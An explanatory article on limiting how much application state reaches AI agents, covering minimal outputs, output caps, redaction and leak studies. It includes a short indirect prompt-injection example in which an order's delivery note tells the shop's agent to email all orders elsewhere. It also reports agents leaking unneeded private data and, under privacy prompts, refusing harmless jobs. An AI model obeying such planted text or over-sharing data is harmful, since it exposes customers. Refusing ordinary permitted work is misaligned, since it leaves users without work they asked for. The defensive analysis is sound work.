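# Limiting how much application state an AI agent sees: minimal outputs, observation caps and audit records

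## How application state reaches an AI agent

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses each step of a task and ordinary software carries it out. Agents do most of their work through other applications, such as a shop's order system, a calendar, a folder of files or a web page. An application's state is the data it holds while it runs, such as records, settings, session data and what is on screen. The application keeps this data in its store, which can be in memory or in a database. When an agent asks for something, the application often returns far more state than the task needs. Engineers have several ways to cut the excess, each of which acts somewhere on the data's path from the store to the model.

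### The agent loop

A language model cannot open a database or press a button, so the developer gives it a list of capabilities. Each capability is a named operation that an application offers, with a description and a schema (a formal statement of the arguments the operation accepts). Developers usually call such an operation a tool.

*How tool use works*, a guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes how a model and a program exchange data. The developer's program sends the model the user's message and the list of tools. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The program runs the operation, such as a database query, and sends a new request containing the original messages, the model's reply and the tool's output. The cycle repeats if the model requests another tool and ends when it writes its answer.

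The model receives a tool's schema and whatever result the program sends, but never the code behind the tool. This lets the developer control what the model sees of the result. After running the operation and before sending the next request, the program holds the full observation, which is everything the capability produced. The returned view is the part or version of it that the program passes on. In the simplest agents the two are identical, because the program copies the output straight through. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers. The developer never assembles the results of those tools, so the provider largely decides what to return.

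### Why a result stays

A model's context is the text it receives for one request, including earlier tool results. OpenAI describes each request as independent and stateless in its guide to conversation state. The model retains nothing from the previous request, so the program has to send the history again each time.

Anthropic gives an example in the documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents. A user asks for a fix to some failing tests. Over four turns, the agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and reports success. Because the context doesn't reset between turns, on the last turn it still holds the original list of failures and the contents of both files as they stood before the edit.

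If a result is *R* tokens long (a token is the unit of text a model processes, about four characters of English) and the program makes *k* requests, counting the one that delivers the result, the model processes *kR* tokens for that result. Providers offer ways to reduce the burden of this repetition, but none reduces how much the model sees. OpenAI lets a developer send the previous response's identifier instead of the whole history, but still bills for every earlier input token in the chain. Anthropic caches repeated text, which lowers the price and the delay.

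When the context nears its limit, Anthropic's kit replaces the older messages, including old results, with a summary, a step it calls compaction. Compaction does not depend on how sensitive the messages are, and a short session may never trigger it. The summary can also keep a private detail while dropping an early instruction from the user. Copies may remain outside the context too. A developer who resumes an Anthropic session gets back the full context of the earlier turns, including the files the agent read. OpenAI keeps response objects for 30 days by default but exempts items attached to a stored conversation from that limit.

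### Three routes from the store to the model

A hypothetical shop has 2,000 orders in its data store. Each order has 20 fields, including the customer's name and address, the items, the price and a payment reference. An order takes up about 400 characters, so all 2,000 take up about 800,000 characters, or roughly 200,000 tokens. If a customer asks the shop's agent whether order 1042 has shipped, the agent needs three values to answer: the order number, the shipping status and the dispatch date.

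Suppose first that the shop's developer has given the agent a general "get state" call. Many web applications keep their state in a single object, and a function that returns the whole object takes a line or two to write. This one function can answer any question, so the developer doesn't have to predict what will be asked. Here it returns all 2,000 orders. If the agent then needs four more requests to finish the conversation, the model takes in a million tokens to report one dispatch date.

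A tool that fetches a single order is much more modest, but such tools commonly return the complete record, and even a few unneeded fields can matter. *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to find the payment date in a transaction log and email it to an auditor. The file-reading tool returns the full transaction record, the model passes it all to the email tool, and the auditor receives the card number and security code along with the date.

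Lin and colleagues define this kind of over-exposure, which they found in 57% of the tool chains they tested, with four sets of data. *D*<sub>total</sub> is everything the agent retrieved at the source, *D*<sub>trans</sub> is what it transmitted to an outside party, *D*<sub>int</sub> is what the user meant to share, and *D*<sub>nec</sub> is what the task strictly required. The over-exposed data is then

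*D*<sub>OE</sub> = (*D*<sub>trans</sub> \ (*D*<sub>nec</sub> ∪ *D*<sub>int</sub>)) ∩ *D*<sub>total</sub>

or, in words, whatever came from the source and went out although the task did not require it and the user did not mean to share it. The formula counts data only at the exit. A card number that enters the context and travels no further falls outside it. A wider definition, which treats the model as a recipient too, fits application state better: by the time the model has read the number, the company that hosts the model has received it and may have stored it.

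The remaining route is the screen. An agent that operates an application as a person would needs a description of what is displayed. This may be a screenshot or an accessibility tree, the structured list of elements (such as buttons, headings and table cells, with their labels and values) that browsers build for screen readers. Either way, the agent gets a layout designed for people, who skip what they do not need. If the shop's staff page lists 50 orders in full, the description contains all 50, plus every menu and button around them, unless a filter removes some of it first.

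| What reaches the model | Characters | Tokens, roughly | Values the answer does not need |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole store | 800,000 | 200,000 | 39,997 |
| A screen listing 50 orders | 20,000, plus labels | 5,000, plus labels | 997 |
| The complete record of order 1042 | 400 | 100 | 17 |
| The three values | 60 | 15 | 0 |

### WebMCP: pages that offer capabilities

WebMCP is a recently proposed standard that lets a web page declare its operations to the browser's agent, so the agent doesn't have to rely on the screen. Google (2026) contrasts it with the older method, in which an agent has to infer what each button or field is for and can misread the page at each step. The name comes from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely adopted convention for connecting models to tools that usually run on a server. In the Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* draft, the tools are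 JavaScript functions that run in the page itself.

Developers can write these tools either by adding attributes, such as a tool name and a description, to an existing HTML form, or by registering a tool in code with a name, a description and an input schema (InfoQ, 2026). Google opened a public trial starting with Chrome 149, but the draft is not a W3C standard or on the track to become one. Google warns that sites with complex interfaces will probably need rework, and that an agent has to visit a page before it can learn which tools the page has.

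WebMCP makes over-exposure possible but does not require it. The shop could register a tool that takes an order number and returns three values, or one that returns the entire state store. Klepper and Beaufort (2026), in *Imperative API*, list state management among the jobs such tools can do. Google advises developers to keep each output under 1,500 characters, but a complete order easily fits within that limit. The agent's access to other data also makes over-exposure riskier. Huang (2025), in *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, a set of slides from Microsoft, assumes that a browser's agent can inherit the user's identity, hold browsing history and payment details, and reach context from several sites. Whatever one page returns may end up alongside that data.

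### The minimal-output norm

A capability should return what the task needs and make more available only on a justified request. This minimal-output norm has three sources, all older than AI agents.

The oldest is least privilege. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder held that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. Another principle in the paper, which bears on the second half of the norm, is that access should be denied by default and allowed only under listed conditions. A mistake in such a scheme tends to block something legitimate, which somebody soon reports, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets data through and may go unnoticed. For the shop,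 this argues for listing the fields an agent may receive rather than the fields to remove.

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote about programs with fixed jobs. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies their rule to agents, and to information as well as rights. In the paper's design, one agent keeps the user's long-term profile and a fresh agent handles each task. The fresh agent starts with no personal data and must get it through a "data minimizer", a filter that releases what the task requires. If the filter assesses a release as a privacy risk without enough benefit, it withholds the data, and the system may ask the user for an explicit justification before releasing more. This is more complicated than refusing outright, but an outright refusal would sometimes cause the agent to fail.

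Data protection law has a similar rule. Article 5(1)(c) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary in relation to the purposes" of the processing. Lawyers call this data minimisation. Thomas Helbing's *Data Minimization (Article 5(1)(c) GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, stresses that the article tests whether data is adequate, relevant and necessary for a purpose and sets no absolute limit on volume. So 800,000 characters could be lawful for an annual audit, while 400 could be too many for a question about shipping.

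The principle fits agents imperfectly. It covers only personal data, but a store also holds things like supplier prices and access keys, which aren't about anyone but can do harm in the wrong place. The requirement to specify purposes is also awkward to apply. *Principles of Data Protection*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, says that an organisation should determine its specific purposes when it collects the data, but an agent's task arrives later, in whatever words the user chooses.

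Web developers have faced almost the same problem with APIs, the interfaces through which one program requests data from another. In 2019 OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security faults, put "excessive data exposure" on its list for APIs. *API 03:2019 — Excessive data exposure* describes a server that returns whole objects as the database stores them. The app on the user's phone or in the browser displays a few fields, but an attacker who calls the server directly gets the rest. The remedy is to never rely on the client to filter the data. According to the OWASP passage in Traceable's *Excessive Data Exposure*, developers make this mistake because they aim for generic implementations and expose every property without considering how sensitive it is. The "get state" call appeals to developers because it is similarly generic.

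Returning more data than the client needs is a worse fault when the client is an agent. A conventional client contains code that discards the surplus before anyone sees it, so the data is exposed only if there is an attacker. An agent that receives a complete record has no such code unless somebody adds it, so the surplus reaches the model on every ordinary call.

Under this norm, each further request adds another pass through the agent's loop and delays the result, and a tool that returns only three values cannot answer a question its developer did not foresee. Lin and colleagues point out that users sometimes word their tasks so vaguely that developers struggle to tell which data a task requires. The data needed to answer "Has order 1042 shipped?" is easy to identify, but the data needed for "Sort out my order" is not. Vague requests like this rely more on the second half of the norm, under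 which the agent starts with little data and asks for the address or the payment status when it can say why it needs them.

### What an agent may do and what it may see

Most controls on agents govern actions. Anthropic's Agent SDK lets a developer approve some tools in advance, block others and require a person's consent for the rest. If the developer approves the tools for reading and searching files and blocks those that edit files or run commands, the agent can't change anything, but it can still read every file within its reach.

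Google's (2026) security guidance for WebMCP makes the same distinction. A tool that writes acts on the user's behalf, so a site should offer it only to parties it trusts to act for the user. A read-only tool, such as one that lists a user's favourite products, can still reveal information about that user. Google also recommends marking read-only tools with a hint, which helps agents judge when to ask the user for confirmation. The hint is a sensible way to prevent unwanted changes, but it probably also means that reading gets less scrutiny than writing.

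The two limits can differ in strictness, as in Saltzer and Schroeder's example of an airline. A reservation clerk may book and cancel seats for passengers whose names he can supply. Cancelling a seat is a serious act, yet the airline might still bar the same clerk from printing a list of reservations. The shop's agent is in the reverse position after a "get state" call, because it has read 2,000 customers' orders but cannot cancel anything.

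Limits on an agent's actions still help when it has seen too much. Blocking the email tool would have kept the card number from the auditor. But such a limit has to anticipate every way the data could get out, including the agent's own reply to the user, while a card number that never entered the context doesn't need guarding. Limits on what the agent sees also have to be in place before it reads the data. If a developer revokes a capability halfway through a session, the agent's next call will fail, but the orders it has already read stay in the context.

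## What goes wrong when an agent receives a whole store

Suppose the shop's agent has made its "get state" call and holds 2,000 orders in its context, although the customer asked about one. The extra orders can cause harm in five ways. The company that hosts the model receives them. The model may copy some of them into a later call to someone else's service. Hostile text in one order may steer the agent into sending the other orders elsewhere. The records may remain in the conversation history, the agent's memory or the logs after the task ends. Irrelevant records may lead the model to a wrong answer. Only the harm from hostile text requires an attacker; the others can occur with an honest user and tools that work as intended.

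### Disclosure to the model provider

When the model runs on another company's servers, the developer's program discloses the whole store to that company as soon as it sends the next request, even if nobody makes a mistake.

How much private data reaches an agent's context depends partly on the tools. In *AgentPrivArena*, Wang and Zhang (2026) ran agents on working copies of everyday office software, including an email server, two chat systems, a calendar and a knowledge base. Their 389 tasks involved 1,175 sensitive facts, such as diagnoses and salaries, in messages and documents the agents could read. With no safeguards, 79.2% of those facts reached an agent's context. A single read could return facts the task didn't need along with those it did. Some tools also returned more than their purpose required. For example, one chat system's search function was meant for locating messages but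 returned their full text.

Agents also request more data than they need. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,182 tasks, each of which an agent could complete without going outside a minimum scope that the researchers had set beforehand. When an agent had to choose which fields of a record to fetch, the tool accepted either a list of named fields or an asterisk for all of them, and the researchers checked that the short list was enough. The agents still fetched sensitive data from outside the scope in 7% to 52% of cases, depending on the model. GPT-5.1 did so in 20.56% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 48.22%. Models that completed more tasks tended to fetch such data more often, although GPT-5.1 completed almost as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 and did so less than half as often. A developer who adds a narrow option to a tool but keeps the broad one can therefore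 expect agents to still use the broad one some of the time.

It is debatable whether sending the data to the model provider counts as harm. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) treats the step from user to model as trusted, because the user chooses to interact with the agent, and leaves malicious model providers out of its analysis. That is reasonable for what a user types, but less so for a whole store, because the shop's 2,000 customers didn't choose to interact with the agent. A contract limiting what the provider may keep would lower the risk, and running the model on the shop's own servers would keep the data from the provider. In both cases, the orders would still be in the context, and the model could pass them on.

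### Copying into a later call

Agents often use one tool's output to write the next tool's input, and the model decides what to carry over. This is how the auditor who needed a payment date received a card number and its security code. Lin and colleagues built AgentRaft to find such over-exposure automatically.

They began with 6,675 tools from a public marketplace and identified the four most common kinds of work: office collaboration, software development, social media and data management. They then built one agent for each, with 121 functions in total, and ran all four on GPT-5.1. The researchers labelled the functions that fetch a user's information as sources and the functions that pass it on as sinks. They then used software to find which functions could feed data to which others, and this produced 608 chains from a source to a sink.

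For each chain, a language model wrote about five user requests designed to make the agent follow it. Every request named the fields the user wanted to send. Any other field that travelled from the source to the sink was treated as possibly over-exposed, and three language models voted on whether the task had needed it anyway. The researchers also labelled 400 leaking requests themselves, and the vote identified 98% of the fields they had marked as over-exposed, with few false alarms.

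Over-exposure occurred in 347 of the 608 chains (57.07%) and in 1,158 of the 3,035 requests (38.15%). In those 1,158 requests, the agents transmitted 2,756 data fields, of which 1,803 (65.42%) were unnecessary. The 65.42% excludes the 1,877 requests without over-exposure, so it is not the unnecessary share of everything the agents sent.

The other two percentages also don't measure how often agents leak data in ordinary use. Lin and colleagues filled the agents' files with simulated personal data and wrote the requests to drive the agents down particular chains. In the office scenario, where 94 chains leaked, 150 requests guided by the map of chains exposed 93 of them, while 150 requests that a model wrote without the map exposed 11. Real users may well use only a few chains, and nobody knows whether those chains leak.

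The choice of sinks may also inflate the rates. Some sinks write a local file, save a note or add a browser bookmark, so the data may never leave the user's machine. On the other hand, AgentRaft does not count surplus data that only the model's provider receives.

The researchers also describe two cases from commercial products. In Shortwave, an email assistant, a user asked the agent to find a workspace ID in a setup email and send it to a collaborator. The agent also sent integration tokens and bot access tokens, which work like passwords for software and gave the collaborator a way into connected services. In Pokee, a general assistant, a user wanted to send a Zoom account ID from a spreadsheet to a company that redeems online courses. The agent sent the entire record, including the user's mobile number and email address.

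Neither case involved an attacker. Both agents had a legitimate reason to open the document, and both tools returned all of it. Lin and colleagues could not inspect the internals of commercial agents, so the two cases show that the fault occurs in real products but not how often it occurs.

The same problem appears when the private data comes from the user's own request. Li and Xu wrote 20 everyday requests containing personal details and gave them to three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. With an ordinary prompt, 81% to 88% of the tool calls included at least one unnecessary private detail. When asked to email a manager about a day off, all three models mentioned "severe anxiety and panic attacks since the layoffs". All three also named the therapist in the title of a calendar entry for a couples' counselling session, although "Appointment" would have been enough.

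The sample is small, and Li and Xu chose requests likely to cause the error. Their count is also strict because it flags a call for even one surplus item. The models leaked 35% to 41% of the items they could have leaked. But the models had only a sentence or two of private text to choose from, and an agent that has read a store has far more.

### Hostile text

A language model receives instructions and data as one body of text, so it may treat a sentence from a database as an instruction. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions where an agent will read them. In the shop, a customer could use an order's delivery note to ask for all recent orders to be emailed to a certain address. If the model follows the request and the agent has an email tool, the agent will send the orders to that address.

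The attack depends on three conditions: the agent reads text that the attacker controls, holds data worth stealing, and can send that data out. A tool that returns one order limits the first two, because the hostile note enters the context only when someone asks about the attacker's own order, and the agent then holds only that order. A "get state" call loads every customer's notes and addresses together. Any of 2,000 people could then be the attacker, and an unrelated question about order 1042 would be enough to trigger the attack.

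The leak rates in this section come from agents that nobody was trying to trick. Zhang and colleagues assumed no prompt injection or compromised tool in PrivacyPeek, Li and Xu put prompt injection out of scope, and AgentRaft concerns legitimate requests. These rates don't show how much more an agent would leak under attack, and a safeguard that works against carelessness may fail against an attacker. Wang and Zhang built a monitor that checks an agent's outgoing messages, and they warn against relying on it as a security control. The monitor lets a message through when it fails, so an attacker could get past it by making it fail.

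### Survival after the task

An order used to answer one question stays in the context when the user asks the next. In PrivacyPeek, Zhang and colleagues cut off the agent's tools and network access after each task, then asked a follow-up question aimed at one sensitive fact. GPT-5.1 disclosed the fact in 25.38% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 51.86%.

Over-reading does not account for all of these disclosures, since the smallest model in the test, Llama 3.2 3B, revealed the fact in 17% of cases but had fetched out-of-scope data in only 7%. The researchers call the follow-up a stress test, and it does not estimate how often anyone would ask such a question. The risk is greatest when the person asking is not the person the data concerns, as when a customer of the shop keeps chatting after the agent has loaded everybody's orders.

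Data also survives in the records that the agent writes. In *ToolPrivacyBench*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied business processes in which an agent calls several tools in turn, and they specified which tools needed each private fact. For example, a patient's symptom belongs in the clinical record but not in a payment or a notification. They tested nine agents, including ones based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, without an attacker. On the 1,150 cases they wrote themselves, the agents scored between 92 and 98 out of 100 for completing the work.

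The same agents regularly put private facts where they did not belong. Hu and colleagues found that when an agent called a tool that did not need a given fact, it included the fact anyway 51% of the time for support tickets and 35% of the time for handoffs to another team. They also found that free-text fields, such as notes and descriptions, repeatedly carried facts the tool did not need. Unlike the fields in a structured form, these can hold anything in the agent's context, including an unneeded diagnosis.

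A user who sees only the agent's final reply may never learn about the ticket. It stays on file after the session closes, and the whole support team may be able to read it. The private facts in these tests came from the task itself, so the study does not show what agents do with thousands of unrelated records. Agents that keep memory between sessions can also carry data into later ones. Developers' logs add another copy, and deleting that copy may destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

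### Distraction

Surplus data can also cause errors. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that operate websites for a user. In one task, the agent had to add a member to a project on GitLab, a code-sharing site. The material it received contained two account names, a current one and one from a previous employer. The user had clearly stated which account to add, but the model seemed to mix them up.

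This is a single case, and the researchers do not say how often such confusion occurs. Most of the evidence on distraction concerns the length of tool outputs, which matters most for deciding where to cap them. The GitLab case suggests that length is not the only problem, because the second account name was short but looked like a possible answer. A store is full of such records. If the shop's agent reads the dispatch date from order 1024 instead of order 1042, it misinforms one customer and discloses information about another.

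### How far privacy instructions help

One could argue that a capable model can be trusted with the whole store if it is told to be discreet. Such an instruction takes a few lines, works with any tool and still lets the agent answer questions that its developer did not foresee.

AgentDAM (Zharmagambetov et al.) offers the best evidence of this problem. It ran 246 tasks on working copies of a discussion forum, an online shop and GitLab. For each task, the agent received a chat, an email thread or notes that mixed useful details with private ones the task did not need. GPT-4o judged whether each action leaked private information. AgentDAM then repeated the tests with a prompt that warned of surplus information in the material, listed six categories of sensitive data and included worked examples.

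The prompt cut GPT-4o's leaks from 36% of tasks to under 9%, and every other model leaked less too. GPT-4o's task completion fell slightly, from 45.5% to 41.5%, and most of the lost work came from agents refusing harmless jobs such as commenting on a post.

Much of the gain came from forum posts, which accounted for 96 of the 246 tasks. At least one model leaked in 89 of these without the prompt and in 18 with it. In the other 150 tasks, the number with a leak fell only from 73 to 55, and for comments on GitLab it rose by one.

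Li and Xu tested three of the same models, also with and without a privacy instruction containing concrete examples, and got much worse results. Wang and Zhang have since tried a general privacy prompt on newer models.

| Test | Model | Leaks without the instruction | Leaks with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zharmagambetov and colleagues, share of tasks | GPT-4o | 36.2% | 8.5% |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.8% | 6.5% |
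| | Llama 3.3 70B | 11.8% | 6.1% |
| Li and Xu, share of tool calls | GPT-4o | 81.5% | 36.0% |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Wang and Zhang, share of tasks | GPT-5.4 | 33.4% | 27.1% |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 58.8% | 53.9% |
| | Average of five models | 46.8% | 43.0% |

The tests count different things, so the rows cannot be compared exactly. Still, with a privacy instruction, Llama 3.3 70B leaked in 6% of AgentDAM's tasks and in 76% of Li and Xu's tool calls. A developer who measured leaks on one set of tasks would learn little about how often the model leaks on another.

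The difference is probably due in part to how easily a model can separate private details from the task. AgentDAM deliberately used private facts that were irrelevant to the task, such as a colleague's divorce in a conversation about a code change. In Li and Xu's requests, the private facts were often part of the task. Every attempt at instruction failed on five requests, including one for directions from home to a rehabilitation clinic and one for a search about bankruptcy. An agent cannot look up a clinic without revealing something about why the user wants it, and the instruction leaves the model to judge how much it can acceptably reveal.

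The wording of the prompt may matter too. Wang and Zhang's general prompt gave the models no rule for deciding what to share. When they added one, such as whether the task needed the fact, leaks averaged 40.7%, only a slight improvement. They then gave the same rules to a second model that checked each outgoing message and could generalise or block its contents. The average fell to 21.7%, so the rules evidently helped more when they were enforced. Three language models identified the leaks behind all these figures by majority vote, and no human has yet checked the results.

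Newer models may leak less. GPT-5.4 leaked less than the other four models in Wang and Zhang's test, and none of these studies covers the most recent systems. But even a low rate adds up over many tasks. AgentDAM's best result was a leak in about 6% of tasks. At that rate, an assistant would have a roughly 70% chance of leaking at least once in 20 tasks, assuming the tasks were independent. AgentDAM's tasks all contained sensitive material, so an assistant that handles such material less often would take more tasks to reach the same risk.

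Some of the harm happens before an instruction about sharing can take effect. The model reads the instruction in the same request as the data, so the provider already has the data by then. Instructions about what to fetch come early enough to help, but Zhang and colleagues report that prompts removed only a small fraction of the over-reading in PrivacyPeek. Checks on outgoing messages come too late to keep data out of the agent's context. Under the most effective of Wang and Zhang's rules, the second model reduced leaks to 17.8% of tasks, but 74.2% of the sensitive facts still reached the agent's context, compared with 79.2% without a check.

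## Caps on output size

An output cap is a fixed limit on the size of the view a tool returns, in characters, tokens, rows or bytes. The program applies it after the tool has run and before passing the result to the model. A cap can therefore keep data from the model, whereas checks on the agent's outgoing messages come too late to do so. A program can apply a cap to any tool without knowing what the data means, which makes caps easy to adopt but limits how much they protect.

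### How a cap works

The program compares the size of the full observation with a threshold. If the observation is small enough, the model gets all of it. If not, the program can truncate it (keep one part and discard the rest), have a language model summarise it, or spill it. Spilling means writing the observation to storage and giving the model a preview and a handle, a short reference for reading the rest.

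Pydantic's *Tool Output Limits* documents ToolOutputLimits, an add-on that offers all three for Pydantic AI, a Python kit for building agents. The add-on reduces a result once, when the tool returns it, and puts the reduced version into the conversation history, which saves tokens on every later turn.

The developer sets size bands, each pairing a threshold with an action. One of Pydantic's examples truncates results from 5,000 characters, summarises them from 20,000 and spills them from 100,000. If a result reaches several thresholds, the action for the largest one applies. With these bands, the program would spill the shop's 800,000-character store, summarise a 20,000-character list of 50 orders, and pass on a list of 12 orders unchanged. If the developer sets no bands, a single default spills any result of 10,000 characters or more. At 400 characters per order, the default would pass on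 a list of 24 orders unchanged but spill a list of 25.

The cap has some gaps. The component counts characters unless the developer asks for estimated tokens. It counts them after turning structured data into text, so the same orders can fall below a threshold as compact JSON text and above it when the program puts each field on its own line. A tool can also return a main value and some accompanying text, which the component measures separately, so two parts of 9,000 characters each both get through. Images and PDFs pass unreduced. Error messages do too, even when they quote the record that caused the fault, because the model may need the whole message to recover.

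When a program truncates output, it must choose which part to keep. Keeping the start is useful for files whose first lines explain the rest. Build and test output usually has its errors at the end, so that is the part to keep. ToolOutputLimits keeps both ends by default and drops the middle. Developers can change this for each tool and reserve a number of complete final lines, as long as they fit within the cap.

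None of these choices works well for structured data, because part of a JSON document is usually not valid JSON. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, measured this in their own agent, which diagnoses faults from recordings of Linux kernel activity. Its harness, the software around the model, kept only the first 6,000 characters of each result. Over 720 runs, it cut 3,827 of 11,189 results, and all the cut results became invalid JSON. Whether data survived depended on its position in the text, so in the cut results one list reached the model in 99.3% of calls and another in only 4.7%. The cuts weren't needed to save space, since the largest prompt in any run filled less than 6% of the model's context window.

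Sehgal and colleagues then replayed 864 recorded results through a cutter that removes whole records and keeps part of every list, and none of the results broke. Few developers get this behaviour by default. Of seven agent frameworks the researchers examined, two had general-purpose cutters, and both cut by position. LangChain's core package keeps the first 500 characters, and smolagents deletes the middle of anything over 20,000 characters. Three frameworks didn't cut tool output at all. Only one of the seven had a cutter that preserved structure, a shell tool that removes whole lines and reports the removal.

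Summarising avoids broken data but requires another call to a language model. ToolOutputLimits uses the agent's own model for this call unless the developer picks a different one. The agent's context holds only the summary, but the model provider still receives the full observation.

Any of these actions can fail, so the developer can name a fallback for each. For example, a program can try to summarise, spill if the model call fails, and truncate if the write to storage fails. The default spill also falls back to truncation, so if storage fails, the agent loses some data, but the full output doesn't enter its context. If a run has no storage, Pydantic's component stops it at the start.

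After a spill, the model can use one tool to read part of the stored result and another to search it for an exact string. Each call returns at most 50,000 characters and the position at which to continue. The component exempts both tools from the cap because reading a large spill could otherwise cause another spill. Compact JSON puts a whole list on one line, which makes reading by line useless, so Pydantic offers a format with one record per line.

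### Published limits

Google limits each WebMCP output to 1,500 characters. The limit appears in a security guide, but its stated purpose is to avoid triggering an agent's guardrails and to get better results. The guide also allows 500 characters for a tool's description and 150 for each parameter's description. Google expects agents to vary and suggests that developers adjust these limits based on user feedback.

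*Tool Output Design*, a lesson on building a coding agent from the web-hosting company Vercel, sets a different limit for each kind of tool: 500 lines for file reads, 50 matches for searches and the last 5,000 characters of output for shell commands. Most files fit within 500 lines, and 50 matches are probably enough to answer the question behind a search. Vercel says it chose these limits by running real tasks and noticing what caused problems. An agent needs four calls to read a 2,000-line file, which Vercel considers better than one huge result that stays in the context for the rest of the session.

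Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* reports a much higher default cap of 25,000 tokens (roughly 100,000 characters) per tool response in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic limits responses because context is scarce. A conventional program can check an address book one contact at a time using few resources, but an agent that receives every contact has to read them all. The company expects models to handle longer contexts in future but thinks tools that use context efficiently will still be worth having.

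Anthropic also suggests letting the agent choose between a "concise" and a "detailed" response. In its example, a detailed response about a thread on Slack, a workplace chat service, takes 206 tokens. The concise one takes 72 because it returns only the messages, without the identifiers for the thread, channel and users. An agent that needs those identifiers to reply to the thread can ask for the detailed version. Leaving out fields can protect data that a cap would let through, but here the developer picks the fields for their usefulness and the agent picks the version. The agents tested in PrivacyPeek often took a broad option when a narrow one was enough.

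| Limit | Size | Whole orders that fit, at 400 characters each |
|---|---|---|
| Google, WebMCP output | 1,500 characters | 3 |
| Vercel, shell command | 5,000 characters | 12 |
| Pydantic, default before spilling | under 10,000 characters | 24 |
| Vercel, search | 50 matches | 50, with one order per line |
| Anthropic, Claude Code | about 100,000 characters | 250 |
| Vercel, file read | 500 lines | 500, with one order per line |

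A limit on lines or matches does not limit the number of characters. If the shop saved its whole store as a single line of JSON, a 500-line cap would let through all 800,000 characters.

These companies chose their limits to save tokens and help the agent work. None says it chose its number for confidentiality, so there is no reason to expect a recommended value to be right for protecting customers.

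### What a cap leaves exposed

Suppose the shop's developer caps the output of the "get state" call at 10,000 characters and keeps the start of it. Ignoring the space taken by a truncation notice, the agent receives orders 1 to 25 out of 2,000. Order 1042 would still be missing if the cap kept the end of the output (orders 1,976 to 2,000) or part of each end. The cap withholds 98.75% of the orders, but the agent still receives 25 customers' details that it doesn't need and cannot tell whether order 1042 has shipped.

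If the tool accepts a starting position, the agent can ask for the next 10,000 characters. It will reach order 1042 on its 42nd read, by which time it has received 1,050 orders. After 80 reads it has the entire store. In general, if the cap is *C* characters, the store holds *S* and the agent makes *n* calls, the cap permits a total disclosure of

min(*nC*, *S*).

The cap fixes *C* but leaves *n* to the agent, unless a separate policy sets a budget across calls.

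Reading in pieces also makes the model process more tokens. Each read adds about 2,500 tokens to the context, and the program resends all the earlier reads with every request. If the agent makes one read at a time, the model processes 2,500 × (1 + 2 + … + 80) tokens, or 8.1 million, by the time it has received the whole store. With a single uncapped result, it would receive the same data by processing 200,000 tokens in the first request.

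A cap also applies regardless of how sensitive or relevant the data is. The complete record of order 1042 is within every limit in the table, even though it includes 17 values that the answer doesn't need. In AgentRaft's example, the card number and security code sent to the auditor would have taken up about 20 characters. A public 12,000-character product description on the shop's website would exceed Pydantic's default.

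A cap limits how much an agent sees in one call, which is still useful when a careless call would otherwise load everything. With 25 orders in the context instead of 2,000, there are fewer customer delivery notes that could carry hostile instructions, and a successful attack can steal less. To see more, the agent has to make more calls, which a program can count, log or refuse.

### Redaction before truncation

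Redaction means removing or masking sensitive values, such as replacing each card number with asterisks. A program that both redacts and truncates should redact first. If it truncates first, the cut may leave only the first 12 digits of a 16-digit card number. A redactor that looks for 16 digits in a row will miss them, and they will reach the model. A redactor that works by field name can also fail, because the cut may leave invalid JSON that it can't parse.

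The safe order is to redact the full observation, measure what is left, and then truncate, summarise or spill it. Several software layers may each apply a cap, so redaction has to come before the first one. For example, the tool that runs shell commands in Pydantic's kit applies its own limit before ToolOutputLimits receives the result, so a redactor placed between the two would receive truncated text.

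The order matters just as much for the other two actions. A summary may omit a card number, but the model that wrote the summary has already read the number. If a program spills output to a file and redacts only the preview, every secret remains in the file. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a catalogue of design decisions for agent software, lists unredacted secrets in saved output among the cases developers should watch for. Redacting each piece as the model reads it back is also unreliable, because ToolOutputLimits allows reads by byte position. A card number can be split across two pieces, so that neither piece contains enough of it to match the redactor's pattern.

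Redaction removes only what the developer thought to look for. The names, addresses and purchases in a spilled store are still exposed if the model can open the handle. With Pydantic's reading tools, the model could recover all 800,000 characters in about 16 calls, because each call can return five times the amount that triggers a spill. A targeted search exposes much less, but still returns too much by default. If the file has one order per line, a search for "1042" returns the matching order, the two orders before it and the two after it.

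An attacker could exploit the same tools by planting instructions in the preview to read the rest of the file. A spill therefore saves context but withholds nothing from the model, unless access rules or the type of handle prevent the model from opening the file. It also gives the developer another copy of the data to protect, which may outlast the task.

### Silent truncation

Truncation can lead an agent to give wrong answers if it doesn't know that data is missing. Suppose the shop's agent receives 25 orders with no sign that others exist. If a customer asks about order 1042, which isn't among them, the agent may say that there is no such order. If someone asks how many orders are late, it may count the late ones among the 25 and report that number as the shop's total. Vercel considers silent truncation worse than no truncation, because the model acts on partial data as if it were complete.

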